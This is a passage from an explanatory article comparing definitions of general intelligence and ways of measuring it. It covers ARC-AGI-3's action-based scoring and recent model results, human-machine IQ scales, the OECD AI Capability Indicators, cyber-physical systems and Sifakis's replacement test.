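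This argument is persuasive about finished systems but less so about the learners that produce them. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share a structure. Their own definition also requires something that can adapt to any human task, which is broader than the "most economically valuable work" in OpenAI's charter. Each copy of such a learner might specialize after training, but the learner they all started from would be general in much the sense Chollet intends. Goldfeder and colleagues describe their definition as closest to Chollet's, and object mainly to calling it general and to using humans as the benchmark.

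SAI has two other gaps. Goldfeder and colleagues limit the non-human tasks to those with "utility" but leave it to others to define the word, so nobody can yet say which tasks count. Measuring speed alone also ignores what a system already knew. A system that had secretly practised a task would appear to learn it fastest, the problem Chollet's formula was meant to solve.

### Where the four definitions disagree

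| Question | Chollet | Wang | Bennett | Goldfeder and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What matters most? | Skill gained for the priors and experience used | Continuing to adapt despite limited knowledge, time and memory | Range of tasks, with little data and energy | Speed of learning useful tasks |
| Must the system succeed? | Yes, up to a set level | Effort matters more than outcome | Yes | Yes, beyond human level |
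| What role do humans have? | They set the scope and the priors | They are one example of intelligence | A scientist's breadth is the threshold for AGI | They are a standard to exceed |
| How general should it be? | As general as the chosen scope | Open to unforeseen tasks | As general as a scientist | Specialized, but able to learn any human task |

A system that learned any new visual puzzle from three examples, but used as much electricity as a small town and forgot everything each night, would do well by Chollet's formula. The formula leaves out energy, although Chollet suggests that other versions could include it. Bennett would object to the electricity use, and Wang would object to the forgetting, because the system's skill would never build up from one day to the next. Goldfeder and colleagues would first ask whether the puzzles were useful.

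### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, is the most direct attempt so far to measure learning speed. The foundation, which Chollet founded with Mike Knoop, defines AGI as a system that can learn anything a person can, just as efficiently.

By then the earlier puzzles were losing their value as a test. The winner of the first ARC competition, in 2020, solved about 20 percent of them, and by November 2026 the best models solved 98.5 percent, according to ARC Prize. Scores on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set from 2025, had reached 95.8 percent. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) attributes some of the progress to real reasoning ability and some to training on huge numbers of similar puzzles. One piece of evidence for such training is that Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's number code for colours in its reasoning, though its instructions had not mentioned the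 code.

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so reflexes do not matter. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to discover them by trying things. One game, for example, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The games use only Core Knowledge and avoid letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go".

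Anyone can play 25 of the games. ARC Prize keeps the other 110 private. It made them harder than the public games and different from them, so that practising on the public set would help less.

### Scoring by actions

A player's score depends on the number of actions it takes to finish each level on a first attempt. This is a rough stand-in for experience in Chollet's formula. If the human baseline for a level is $h$ actions and the AI system takes $a$, its score for the level is

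$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

with a cap slightly above 100 percent. Taking twice as many actions as the baseline earns 25 percent, and taking ten times as many would earn 1 percent. Thinking is free, as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes, because only moves in the game count. Later levels have more weight, with level 2 counting twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on.

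A system can have considerable success on ARC-AGI-3 and still get a low score, because the squared ratio heavily penalizes extra actions. In a game with six levels, a system that finishes every level but takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25 percent. That is less than the score of a system that matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck, which is $(1+2+3)/21$, or about 29 percent.

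The human baseline comes from a study of more than 450 members of the public at a test centre in San Francisco. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that each person had one attempt per game, with roughly the same information that AI systems get. Most games were each tried by about ten people. ARC Prize paid participants around $130 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved.

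ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100 percent of the games, meaning that at least two people finished each one, not that a typical person can finish them all. In the published results for the 25 public games, people finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 percent. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of fourteen finished another. The private games are harder, so the completion rate for them is presumably lower.

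The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. ARC Prize first used the second-best player, but found that this gave too much weight to luck. A forum user, momom2, complained that the scoring guarantees a high human score, punishes anything slower and hides superhuman performance. The complaint is partly right. The squared ratio heavily penalizes slower play, the cap hides superhuman performance, and the "100 percent" for humans describes a composite of successful players. But ARC Prize publishes the action counts for the public games, so readers can make other comparisons.

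### GPT-6 Astra and later models

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 0.50 percent. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43 percent for OpenAI's next model and 0.18 percent for Anthropic's. Scores rose to 7.78 percent for GPT-5.6 and 30.16 percent for Claude Opus 5 in July. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra nearly completed the test.

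ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two main results on a set of 55 private games, 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent. They come from different harnesses, the software that shows the game to the model and carries its moves back. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's internal reasoning between moves, and condenses it when it becomes too long. The table gives the scores at each setting for how much the model reasons.

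| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer per level on average. That baseline is the median among people who finished the level. Once the strongest models have worked out the rules, they generally play about as efficiently as people, though ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need much more exploration even after they could finish the games. Astra also invented a compact notation for its notes, with short codes for positions, lengths and planned moves.

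Scores from later models confirm the result. ARC Prize's November list gives OpenAI's GPT-6.2 100.00 percent, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 99.09 percent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 97.72 percent. The list does not label the harnesses, but its figure for GPT-6, 99.95 percent, matches the Provider Adapter result. Smaller models are far behind. An October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 78.1 percent of ARC-AGI-2 but scored only 5.81 percent on ARC-AGI-3, so skill at the static puzzles does not guarantee skill at the games.

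Astra is efficient in the number of actions it takes, but not in money or energy. Its 99.9 percent run cost about $19,000, or roughly $340 a game. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game they attempted, before bonuses, and estimates that the energy a player's brain uses in a whole session would cost less than a cent as electricity. This inefficiency would count against Astra under Bennett's definition, but it does not affect the ARC-AGI-3 score.

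### Where the system ends

With the same model, switching from the Standard harness to the Provider Adapter raised Astra's score by 36 points at maximum effort and by 80 at low effort. The score varied by 45 points with the Standard harness depending on how much the model reasoned, but by only 3 with the Provider Adapter. A likely explanation is that under the Standard harness Astra had to keep reconstructing its understanding of a game from its own notes. When Astra solved a game with both harnesses, the Provider Adapter runs used 49 percent fewer tokens, the units of text a model processes.

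Whether Astra's score is 62.7 or 99.9 percent therefore depends on whether preserved reasoning counts as part of the system. Chollet's definitions suggest that it does. *On the Measure of Intelligence* defines an intelligent system as including an internal state that it updates after each piece of feedback, so erasing most of that state between moves changes the system being tested. The human comparison also supports counting it, because the people in San Francisco remembered their reasoning between moves.

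ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because it treats every company's model alike, and because ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The first reason is a good one for anyone comparing models, but the second is weaker, since it is unclear why a general intelligence should have to work without its own train of thought.

Additions that contain strategies for the games should be treated differently from those that don't. Before launch, researchers at Duke University built a harness after seeing a few of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0 with or without it. ARC Prize concluded that scores achieved with such harnesses reflect the designers' intelligence as well as the model's. In Chollet's terms, the designers had supplied priors. The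 Provider Adapter contains no strategies for the games, so it does not have this problem.

It is less clear whether a test should allow tools. In another experiment, ARC Prize let Astra write and run code, and in the maze game it built separate programs for navigation, combat and predicting the patrols. The human players had no computer to program, so ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. Hendrycks and colleagues, who switch tools off, disagree on the same question with Burnell and colleagues, who would test the whole product.

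The choice of harness also affects how fast progress seems. The launch scores came from a simple set-up closer to the Standard harness, so the fairest comparison is a rise from 0.5 to 62.7 percent in about six months.

### Why passing ARC-AGI-3 does not prove AGI

ARC Prize calls Astra's results meaningful progress but says "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It had said at launch that completing the test would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, but much of what people learn to do has neither.

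This position is consistent with ARC Prize's definition. A system that cannot learn simple games as efficiently as people does not meet the definition, but one that can might still be unable to learn nursing or negotiation. A few months earlier, ARC Prize had presented its human results with the words "We do not yet have AGI." The drawback is that a series of tests like this can show only that AGI has not arrived. ARC Prize describes the gap between AI and human ability as a moving target and designs a new test as the old one becomes less useful. It is now considering how to test open-ended innovation, which is close to what Bennett's artificial scientist would need. Many people would struggle with that too, so such a test might no longer meet the original standard of being easy for humans.

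A more basic limitation is that counting actions controls for experience but not for priors. Astra may have been trained on many similar games, and the human players had probably played video games too. Keeping the test games private and unusual reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. By Chollet's formula, Astra's results show remarkable learning if its relevant priors were small but much less if they were very large, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell which is true.

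The test also provides little evidence about Wang's kind of learning, which continues from task to task. Astra's notes last for only one game, while the human players attempted about nine games in a session and could apply what they learned in earlier games to later ones. Testers could examine this kind of learning by giving a model all 55 games in random order, letting it keep its notes throughout, and checking whether it needed fewer actions relative to the human baseline in the later games.

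## Scales that rank humans, software and robots together

ARC-AGI-3 compares people and machines at one kind of game. Some researchers want a more ambitious test that could score a person, a chatbot, a robot and perhaps an ape on the same scale.

The main argument for a common scale is that "smarter than a human" has no clear meaning without one. If people take one test and machines take another, nobody can say whether a machine's score of 90 is better than a person's 80. *On the universal definition of intelligence* adds that "more intelligent" should mean the same thing when comparing two people as when comparing two AI systems, because otherwise the same term would refer to two different concepts.

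A common test would also have practical uses. Insa Cabrera (2010), in *Una arquitectura para la evaluación de sistemas inteligentes*, imagines people and software agents building a website together. They would need a quick way to check whether a new person or agent can reason well enough to join.

An ordinary IQ score cannot rank humans, software and robots together, because it compares a person with a population. Insa Cabrera (2011) points out in *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales* that machines are not a species and that nobody can draw a representative sample of them. A common scale therefore needs either a score that does not depend on a population or an agreement to measure everything against people.

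### Liu and Shi's AI IQ

In *Quantitative Analysis of Whether Machine Intelligence Can Surpass Human Intelligence*, Liu and Shi (2015) calculated an "IQ" that is a score out of 100, not an IQ in the usual sense. They assumed that any intelligent system, living or artificial, acquires knowledge, masters it, creates new knowledge and feeds results back to the world. Their model, which they call the standard intelligence model, takes the basic design of a computer (input, output, memory and processing) and adds a part that creates knowledge.

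They divided the four abilities into 15 subtests and asked 20 psychologists to help set the weights. If $F_i$ is the score on subtest $i$, from 0 to 100, and $W_i$ is its weight, the AI IQ is

$$Q = \sum_{i=1}^{15} F_i\, W_i$$

A test in 2014 covered 50 search engines and 150 people, 50 each at ages 6, 12 and 18. A search engine had to give the right answer in its first result within three minutes. The table shows how many points the three age groups and Google, the best of the search engines, earned for each ability.

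| Ability | What the subtests cover | Maximum | Google | Age 6 | Age 12 | Age 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring knowledge | Taking in "1+1=?" as text, speech or a picture | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Mastering knowledge | General knowledge, translation, arithmetic, putting things in order | 20 | 13.5 | 5.5 | 10.5 | 17 |
| Creating knowledge | Analogies, stories, guessing, picking the odd one out, finding rules | 60 | 0 | 30 | 54 | 60 |
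| Feeding back knowledge | Answering in text, speech or pictures | 10 | 3 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | | 100 | 26.5 | 55.5 | 84.5 | 97 |

Much of the gap between people and search engines comes from the creative subtests. Google did better than the 12-year-olds at mastering knowledge, but every search engine scored zero for creating it, an ability that carries 60 percent of the weight. If the four abilities counted equally, Google would have about 49 points and the six-year-olds about 69, which would put Google at 71 percent of the six-year-olds' score instead of 48 percent.

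A high weight for creativity is defensible, since most people would not call a system intelligent if it only repeated stored facts. But a task's weight depends on how the designers classify it. In the 2014 version of the scale, picking the odd one out from a snake, a tree and a tiger counted as creating knowledge and was worth 12 points, twice as much as arithmetic. An expanded version in *Three IQs of AI Systems and their Testing Methods* (Liu, Shi and Liu, 2017) lists the same task under mastering knowledge but leaves the weights blank, so nobody can calculate a score from it.

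The human scores are also less reliable than they look. Every group's subtest scores are multiples of 25, the value of one question. Averages over 50 people would rarely all be multiples of 25, so the figures are presumably rounded or typical results. Liu and Shi do not report how much scores varied among people of the same age. They concluded that machines were advancing quickly in simple abilities and slowly in creative ones, but they had tested each system only once, so they could not measure a rate of change.

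A second round of tests began in 2016. Liu, Shi and Liu (2017), in *Intelligence Quotient and Intelligence Grade of Artificial Intelligence*, compared the new machine scores with the human scores from 2014.

| System | 2014 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 26.5 | 47.28 |
| Duer | not listed | 37.2 |
| Baidu | 23.5 | 32.92 |
| Sogou | 22 | 32.25 |
| Bing | 13.5 | 31.98 |
| Microsoft's Xiaobing | not listed | 24.48 |
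| Apple's Siri | not listed | 23.94 |

Google still scored below the six-year-olds. However, the other three abilities were worth only 40 points in total, so if the weights had not changed, Google must have earned at least 7 points for creating knowledge. All these machine scores are now out of date. One of the tasks on which every search engine scored zero was to tell a story about a rainbow, a panda and a hunter, and any good chatbot of 2026 can do that.

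Liu and colleagues also sort systems into grades. Stones are in grade 1 because they exchange no information with a tester. An appliance whose program never changes is in grade 2, a computer that accepts upgrades is in grade 3, and a system that shares knowledge over a network is in grade 4. Grade 5, which includes humans, requires the ability to create knowledge, but any creative score above zero is enough. A machine that managed one simple analogy could therefore be in the same grade as a great novelist, and Google's 2016 system may already have qualified.

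The 2017 scale is better suited to robots. It adds tests of moving to a chosen place, changing the physical world, telling friends from enemies and disguising one's intentions. Liu and colleagues treat people, animals, robots and software as equal agents when measuring general IQ. For products, they propose a separate "service IQ", which measures how well a system serves people, and a "value IQ", the service IQ divided by the price.

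### The anytime test and its human-machine experiment

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe wanted a common test that did not rely on a hand-picked list of human abilities. They started from the same idea as Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence, which measures an agent's reward across many environments, and tried to turn it into a practical test.

Their test is meant to be universal, able to apply to people, animals, robots, groups and mixtures of these. It is also "anytime", meaning that a tester can stop it early for a rough score or let it run longer for a more reliable one. The test adapts to the agent's speed and level, so different agents can be given different problems.

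The environments must give an agent that acts at random an expected reward of zero, and they must never leave an agent permanently stuck in a situation where its rewards are good or bad whatever it does. The second condition rules out traps like Leike and Hutter's "hell".

In *Comparing humans and AI agents* (2011), Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues tried a simplified version that did not adapt to the test-taker. The player moves between cells on a screen. Two other characters, Good and Evil, repeat a fixed pattern of moves and leave positive and negative rewards in the cells they visit. The player can see everything but has to work out which symbol is Good and where it will go next. The test had seven exercises, each with three to nine cells, and 350 moves in total.

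Twenty students and staff from a university department took the test, as did Q-learning, a standard method that continually updates its estimates of how much reward each action brings in each situation. On a scale from −1 to 1, the people averaged 0.237 and Q-learning averaged 0.259, a difference that was not significant. Both did worse as the patterns became more complex. The correlation between complexity and reward was −0.257 for people and −0.444 for Q-learning.

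The small sample does not account for the result. Judging by the published statistics, the people's true average is unlikely to be more than about 0.05 above Q-learning's and could be as much as 0.09 below it.

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues did not consider Q-learning very intelligent, so they concluded that the test was failing to measure the real difference between it and people. Some of their explanations concern this set-up. For example, they had tried 400 combinations of settings for Q-learning and used the best, and Good and Evil never reacted to the player.

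A more basic explanation is that Legg and Hutter's approach gives most weight to very simple environments, where there is little to understand. Making the environments more complex does not help much, because a complex environment generated at random is still unlikely to contain anything like a conversation, a rival or a skill that builds on an earlier one. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues recommended giving more weight to environments where agents have to interact and accumulate knowledge.

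Earlier research found that a fairly simple program could do well on IQ tests. A test may therefore work for ranking people and machines separately but be useless for ranking them together.

Rejecting a test because it ranks obvious cases wrongly is not circular, since researchers need the test for difficult cases and can't trust it there if it fails the obvious ones. A thermometer that gave the same reading for ice and boiling water would be a bad thermometer, however good the theory behind it. The main risk is bias, because researchers who keep only the tests that people win may end up measuring how closely a machine resembles a person.

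### Carnap's criteria and a definition based on prediction

*On the universal definition of intelligence* offers a more orderly way to choose between scales. It borrows four criteria, which Wang had also used, from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. Carnap proposed them for replacing a vague everyday concept with one that scientists can use:

- Similarity: the new concept should apply in most of the cases where people used the old one.
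- Exactness: its wording should have one clear meaning.
- Fruitfulness: it should lead to general laws, predictions and measurements.
- Simplicity: it should be no more complicated than necessary.

A definition can depart somewhat from ordinary use. Zoologists stopped counting whales as fish because a narrower concept of fish was more useful. Carnap held that definitions of this kind are more or less satisfactory than the alternatives, rather than right or wrong. By these criteria, the test with Good and Evil was exact but not similar enough to what people mean by intelligence.

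The paper uses the criteria to compare six definitions: IQ scores, complex problem solving, collecting rewards, adapting to an environment, learning efficiently and predicting. It finds prediction the most promising of these but incomplete, because few people would call a weather-forecasting system intelligent. It therefore defines intelligence as "the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from that prediction".

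Suppose two people correctly predict a large olive harvest. One uses less olive oil until the price falls, while the other reserves olive presses cheaply and rents them out at harvest time at a high price. Their predictions are equally good, but the second person benefits more and so counts as more intelligent. Requiring benefit as well as accurate prediction also meets Legg and Hutter's objection to tests of prediction alone.

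The paper suggests testing people and machines in the same simulated world. In one example, the task is to dry laundry outdoors. The tester controls the weather and the accuracy of the forecast, and asks the test-taker when to hang the clothes out and bring them in. The tester uses the answers to measure how well the test-taker predicts, and the wetness of the clothes at the end to measure how much the test-taker benefited.

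This is a fair test of laundry, but the paper gives no rule for combining the two results into one score, or laundry with other tasks, so its definition is less exact than Legg and Hutter's formula or even the AI IQ.

The paper's claim that nobody can yet measure the intelligence of commercial AI agents is harder to defend. It divides prediction into reactive prediction, such as seeing that a pen is about to roll off a table, and spontaneous prediction, such as planning a trip without any outside trigger. It argues that these agents lack either spontaneous prediction or the capacity to benefit. But a robot that brought in dry clothes would do well on the paper's test, and GPT-6 Astra wrote a program to predict the patrols in ARC-AGI-3's maze game. A critic could reply that the game prompted this prediction, but a test also prompts the predictions of a person taking it.

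### The OECD AI Capability Indicators

The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, took a less theoretical approach. In June 2025 it published a trial version of its AI Capability Indicators, which more than 50 experts had helped develop over five years. The indicators are nine scales with five levels each. Level 1 covers problems that AI has already solved, and level 5 is meant to match every aspect of the corresponding human ability.

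The OECD chose human abilities as its reference because they change slowly, whereas AI systems soon outgrow a benchmark. It also wanted to avoid listing jobs task by task, because a modern economy has thousands of tasks, but the basic abilities behind them are few enough for a government official to follow.

The table gives the OECD's rating of the best AI on each scale, and part of its description of level 5.

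| Scale | Rating | Part of what level 5 requires |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Learning any language from a small amount of data |
| Social interaction | 2 | Fitting into any social setting, with unlimited social memory |
| Problem solving | 2 | Solving messy problems that involve people and several fields |
| Creativity | 3 | Producing work as good as that of world-class creators |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 to 3 | Deciding when to delegate a task or abandon it |
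| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Doing scientific research or arguing legal cases |
| Vision | 3 | Handling every change of light, angle and scene that people can |
| Manipulation | 2 | Helping someone dress, with a skilled person's speed and precision |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Assisting people with disabilities at home |

The indicators are broader than most definitions of AGI because they include two robotics scales. On the manipulation scale, a level 2 robot can pick toy blocks off a table and put them in a container, a level 3 robot can set a table for a meal, and a level 4 robot can unload a dishwasher. The robotic intelligence scale covers the ability to combine movement, perception, planning and social skills. A fruit-picking robot is at level 2, and a robot that chooses from the available ingredients and cooks with them is at level 4.

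The ratings rest on uneven evidence. For vision, the experts sampled 120 applications and found half of them at level 2 and only three at level 4. Creativity and social interaction have few good tests, so those ratings depend more on judgement.

The OECD's ratings are out of date. The OECD set them in November 2024, before GPT-5, and planned a first update for the beginning of 2026. In mid-2026, the web page for its *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills* project had a new measure for occupations but no revised ratings. A 3 for language therefore describes systems like GPT-4o, not the models of late 2026.

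The OECD suggests that level 5 on all nine scales could serve as a benchmark for human-level general intelligence. But each rating describes the best AI of any kind, so different systems could reach level 5 on different scales. The level 2 rating for problem solving, for instance, reflects specialized planning software. Language models could handle problems in everyday wording, a level 3 skill, but only if the problems themselves were level 1. A benchmark for AGI would need to require a single system to reach level 5 on every scale.

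Level 5 also corresponds to different levels of human ability on different scales. For manipulation it means the ability of a skilled person, and for creativity that of a world-class creator, with the general population at level 4. For social interaction it includes unlimited memory, which nobody has, so no ordinary adult would reach level 5 on every scale. The OECD acknowledges that its scales vary between average and expert performance and plans to make the baselines clearer.

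### Mapping the indicators to occupations

In 2026 the OECD used the indicators to estimate how close AI is to doing various jobs. Its AI Capability Gap index compares what an occupation requires on the nine scales with what AI can do. A small gap means that the occupation is more exposed to AI. The measure covers roughly 900 occupations, according to Wealth Professional's *OECD maps AI’s biggest job risks but could there be an upside?*

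Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* reports that office and administrative support has the smallest total gap, followed by production, food preparation and serving, and sales. Jobs that depend on judgement, social interaction or varied physical work have larger gaps. Robots could barely handle slippery objects when the OECD rated them, but food preparation probably still has a small total gap because such jobs require fairly low levels on most of the other scales.

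As with Hendrycks and colleagues' scores, a total can hide a missing ability. An employer might automate most of a job that has small gaps on three scales, but one large gap, such as in handling food, could keep a person in the job. The OECD does not present the index as a forecast of job losses, which will also depend on costs, regulation and how employers reorganize the work. If the index still uses the ratings from 2024, it understates how close AI now is to doing office work in particular.

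### Scales that grade the task

Unlike the OECD's other eight scales, its metacognition scale grades tasks by how much they demand. José Hernández-Orallo, one of the designers of the anytime test, and Kexin-Jiang Chen defined its levels without referring to AI or humans. In their level 1 example, a robot has to tell the user how long it will take to make a cold soup for lactose-intolerant guests. Making the soup may be hard for a robot, but the task doesn't require the robot to monitor its own thinking much. In the level 3 example, a robot comes across an unfamiliar door handle and has to look for information or experiment.

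According to the OECD, researchers rated language models by estimating how demanding each question in three existing benchmarks was, then comparing the models' performance with those demand levels. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generally scored at levels 2 to 3. A person could answer the same questions and be rated the same way, so a demand scale is a better common measure than a phrase like "human-like flexibility", which is useful only to someone who already knows how flexible humans are.

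The numbers still need a meaning that holds across abilities, since a level 3 in memory and a level 3 in planning might otherwise have nothing in common. One solution is to anchor them to the human population. For example, a level 1 task could be one that a tenth of adults can do, a level 2 task one that a hundredth can do, and so on:

$$\text{level} = -\log_{10}(\text{share of adults who can do the task})$$

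A system that reliably handled level 3 tasks would then match the best person in a thousand at that ability. The scale would include both average adults and experts, so nobody would have to choose one as the standard. However, the share of people who can handle tasks at each level is hard to estimate, especially for abilities that few people have ever tried to use.

### Which scales stop at the human level

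These proposals differ in how much room they leave above people.

| Scale | Where humans are | Top of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| AI IQ | 97 at age 18 | 100, for answering every question correctly |
| Intelligence grades | Grade 5 | Grade 6, where all abilities approach infinity |
| Anytime test | Wherever they score | No limit on the difficulty of the environments |
| Prediction and benefit | Wherever they score | None stated |
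| OECD indicators | Meant to be level 5 | Level 5 |
| Demand levels anchored to the population | Spread along the scale | No limit in principle |

The AI IQ leaves almost no room for scores above human ones. A machine could beat the 18-year-olds by at most 3 points, and only on general knowledge and translation, where they made their few mistakes. Grade 6 has no upper limit, but Liu and colleagues compare it to an all-knowing God, so it would not help distinguish two machines that were both somewhat better than people.

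The OECD may extend its scales, but under its approach new levels would be needed only for machines that do things no human can, not for those that do human tasks faster or more accurately. This would leave out much of what people mean by superhuman ability. A system that did a decade of a scientist's work in an afternoon would still be at level 5, because a scientist could have done the same work.

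A scale based on the share of people who can do a task needs another measure of difficulty, such as the complexity of the environment, to rank tasks that nobody can do. If each level divides that share by ten, only one person in ten billion could do a level 10 task, and since about eight billion people are alive, probably nobody can. The anytime test already measures complexity, but people and Q-learning got similar scores on its prototype, so complexity alone is not yet a reliable guide to how much intelligence a task requires.

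## Humans and robots as cyber-physical systems, and whether a body counts

One proposed basis for placing people and robots on the same scale is that both are cyber-physical systems, in which computation, sensing and physical action form a feedback loop.

### The feedback loop in a robot and in a person

Suppose a robot arm has to bring its gripper to a cup 40 cm away. A camera measures where the gripper is, a computer works out how far it still has to go, and motors move it. The camera then measures again. In the simplest controller that *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes, the command depends only on the remaining error:

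$$e = r - y, \qquad u = K e$$

Here $r$ is the position of the cup, $y$ is the measured position of the gripper, and $u$ is how far the arm moves next. If $K$ is 0.5, the arm moves 20 cm and then 10 cm. If somebody then pushes the cup 6 cm further away, the next measurement gives an error of 16 cm instead of 10 cm, and the arm moves 8 cm. A robot that had planned a single 40 cm movement would have stopped 6 cm short of the cup.

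The measurements also have to be recent. If each one reaches the computer a cycle late, the same arm moves 20 cm, another 20 cm and then 10 cm, ending 10 cm past a stationary cup. The *Framework for Cyber-Physical Systems* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) therefore includes timing in its definition. It describes these systems as combining computation, communication, sensing and physical action to perform "time-sensitive functions".

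A person reaching for a cup goes through a similar loop. Sight and the sense of limb position show how far the hand has to go. The nervous system adjusts the movement, the muscles carry it out, and the senses register the new position. *Information Processing* quotes a passage in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener describes picking up a pencil in this way. Wiener wrote that people choose to pick up the pencil rather than to contract one muscle after another, and that at each stage of the movement there is less left to do.

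Wiener made this resemblance the basis of a field called cybernetics. Manzoor (2017), in *Towards a Cybernetic Foundation for Natural Resource Governance*, describes a 1943 essay in which Wiener, Arturo Rosenblueth and Julian Bigelow argued that all purposeful behaviour needs negative feedback, meaning corrections that reduce the gap between the result and the goal. They also distinguished predictive from non-predictive behaviour. A falcon dives where it expects the rabbit to be, while an amoeba can move towards a light but cannot track a moving one. Wiener's 1948 book *Cybernetics* applied these ideas to animals, machines and societies. Helen Gill of the US National Science Foundation coined the term "cyber-physical system" around 2006, according to *The Past, Present and Future of Cyber-Physical Systems*.

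A thermostat runs the same loop, so being a cyber-physical system is not a sign of intelligence. *Physical AI* notes that such a system can work well with fixed rules and little ability to infer or adapt.

### Three claims about people

Someone who describes both people and robots in these terms could mean any of three things:

- People are parts of cyber-physical systems, as drivers are parts of a traffic system.
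- People and robots are interchangeable parts, so an engineer could swap one for the other.
- A single person is a cyber-physical system, with a brain that computes and a body that senses and acts.

The claim that people are parts of cyber-physical systems has good support. NIST lists four roles for them: controlling the system or sharing control, using it, consuming its output, and being what it measures and acts on. A nurse who sets an insulin pump controls the system, and the patient is what it measures and acts on. *Elaborating the Human Aspect of the NIST Framework for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Griffor, Wollman and colleagues, 2018) lists humans among the components, together with digital, analog and physical ones.

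*A Holistic Review of Cyber–Physical–Social Systems* (Sobb, Turnbull and Moustafa, 2023) describes traditional work on cyber-physical systems as treating people as outside the system. Research on cyber-physical-social systems includes them, along with their relationships and social norms. The review contrasts a modern factory, where workers choose from a limited set of responses, with a disaster relief effort that has to combine sensor readings with unstructured reports from groups of people.

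In that relief effort, a resident who reports a flooded road does the same job as a gauge that measures the water, but the two are not interchangeable. The resident might be repeating a rumour, and might also know something no gauge could measure, such as which neighbours cannot walk. NIST itself says that humans "function in a different way than the other components". Swapping people and devices during a task can also be dangerous. *Testing System Intelligence* (Sifakis, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that asks its human supervisor to take over when there is too little time to do so.

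Very little published work supports the claim that a person is a cyber-physical system. Griffor and colleagues make the most direct statement, quoted in Control Engineering's *The human aspect of cyber-physical systems*, that humans can play a role "as a CPS component, as CPS operators and as the CPS themselves". The article does not explain the last of these roles. *Optimization and Control of Cyber-Physical Vehicle Systems* compares the cyber and physical parts of a vehicle to an animal's mind and body, but only as an analogy.

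NIST's framework could support either answer to whether a human body counts as a cyber-physical system. It requires a flow of decisions together with a flow of information or action, and a person has all of these. But it describes such systems as including "engineered" networks of components, and nobody engineered the human body.

Whether people count as cyber-physical systems matters little, because a definition that includes them would also include falcons. Sharing the label gives no reason to think that a person and a robot have equally general abilities, or that the same test would suit both.

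### Classifying robots and AI agents

In *Beyond Tools and Persons*, Ning and Ding (2026) propose a classification for deciding how the law should treat robots and AI agents. They add social (relationships with people) and thinking (setting goals and planning) dimensions to the usual two, cyber (computation and data) and physical (a body and its surroundings). They rate a system's involvement in each as minimal, moderate or deep. A robot arm bolted to a factory floor has a body, but its physical involvement is low because it works in a small fixed space.

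| Tier | Involvement | Examples | Legal treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confined Actors | One or two dimensions, with minimal social involvement | Industrial robot arms, recommendation algorithms | Stricter product liability |
| Socially-Aware Interactors | Three or more, with at least moderate social involvement | Companion robots, AI tutors | Duties of care towards users, limited rights for the system |
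| CPST-Integrated Agents | Deep in all four | Future AGI, autonomous city infrastructure | A limited legal personhood, similar to a company's |

A machine's tier depends on how people use it as well as on its design. A cleaning robot could move up a tier without any technical change if it became an elderly person's main companion.

Ning and Ding classify machines, not people, and they do not try to measure general intelligence. They give future AGI as an example of their top tier, but that tier requires deep physical involvement, so an AGI that ran only on servers would not qualify, however capable it was.

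### Sifakis's replacement test

People and machines may not be interchangeable in general, but one might still be able to replace the other at a particular task. Sifakis, a computer scientist, turns this into a test. System $S_1$ can replace system $S_2$ if it succeeds in every case where $S_2$ does:

$$\text{for every case } t:\quad P\big(t,\, C[S_2](t)\big) \Rightarrow P\big(t,\, C[S_1](t)\big)$$

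Here $C$ is the context in which the systems work, $C[S](t)$ is what happens when system $S$ handles case $t$ in that context, and $P$ is true if the result counts as a success. Either system can be a person or a machine.

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a robot can replace a porter who carries blood samples to the laboratory. A delivery succeeds if the sample arrives undamaged within 15 minutes.

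| Case | Porter | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary delivery | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Crowded corridor | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Lift out of order | Succeeds, using the stairs | Fails |
| Fortieth delivery of the shift | Fails, too tired to arrive in time | Succeeds |

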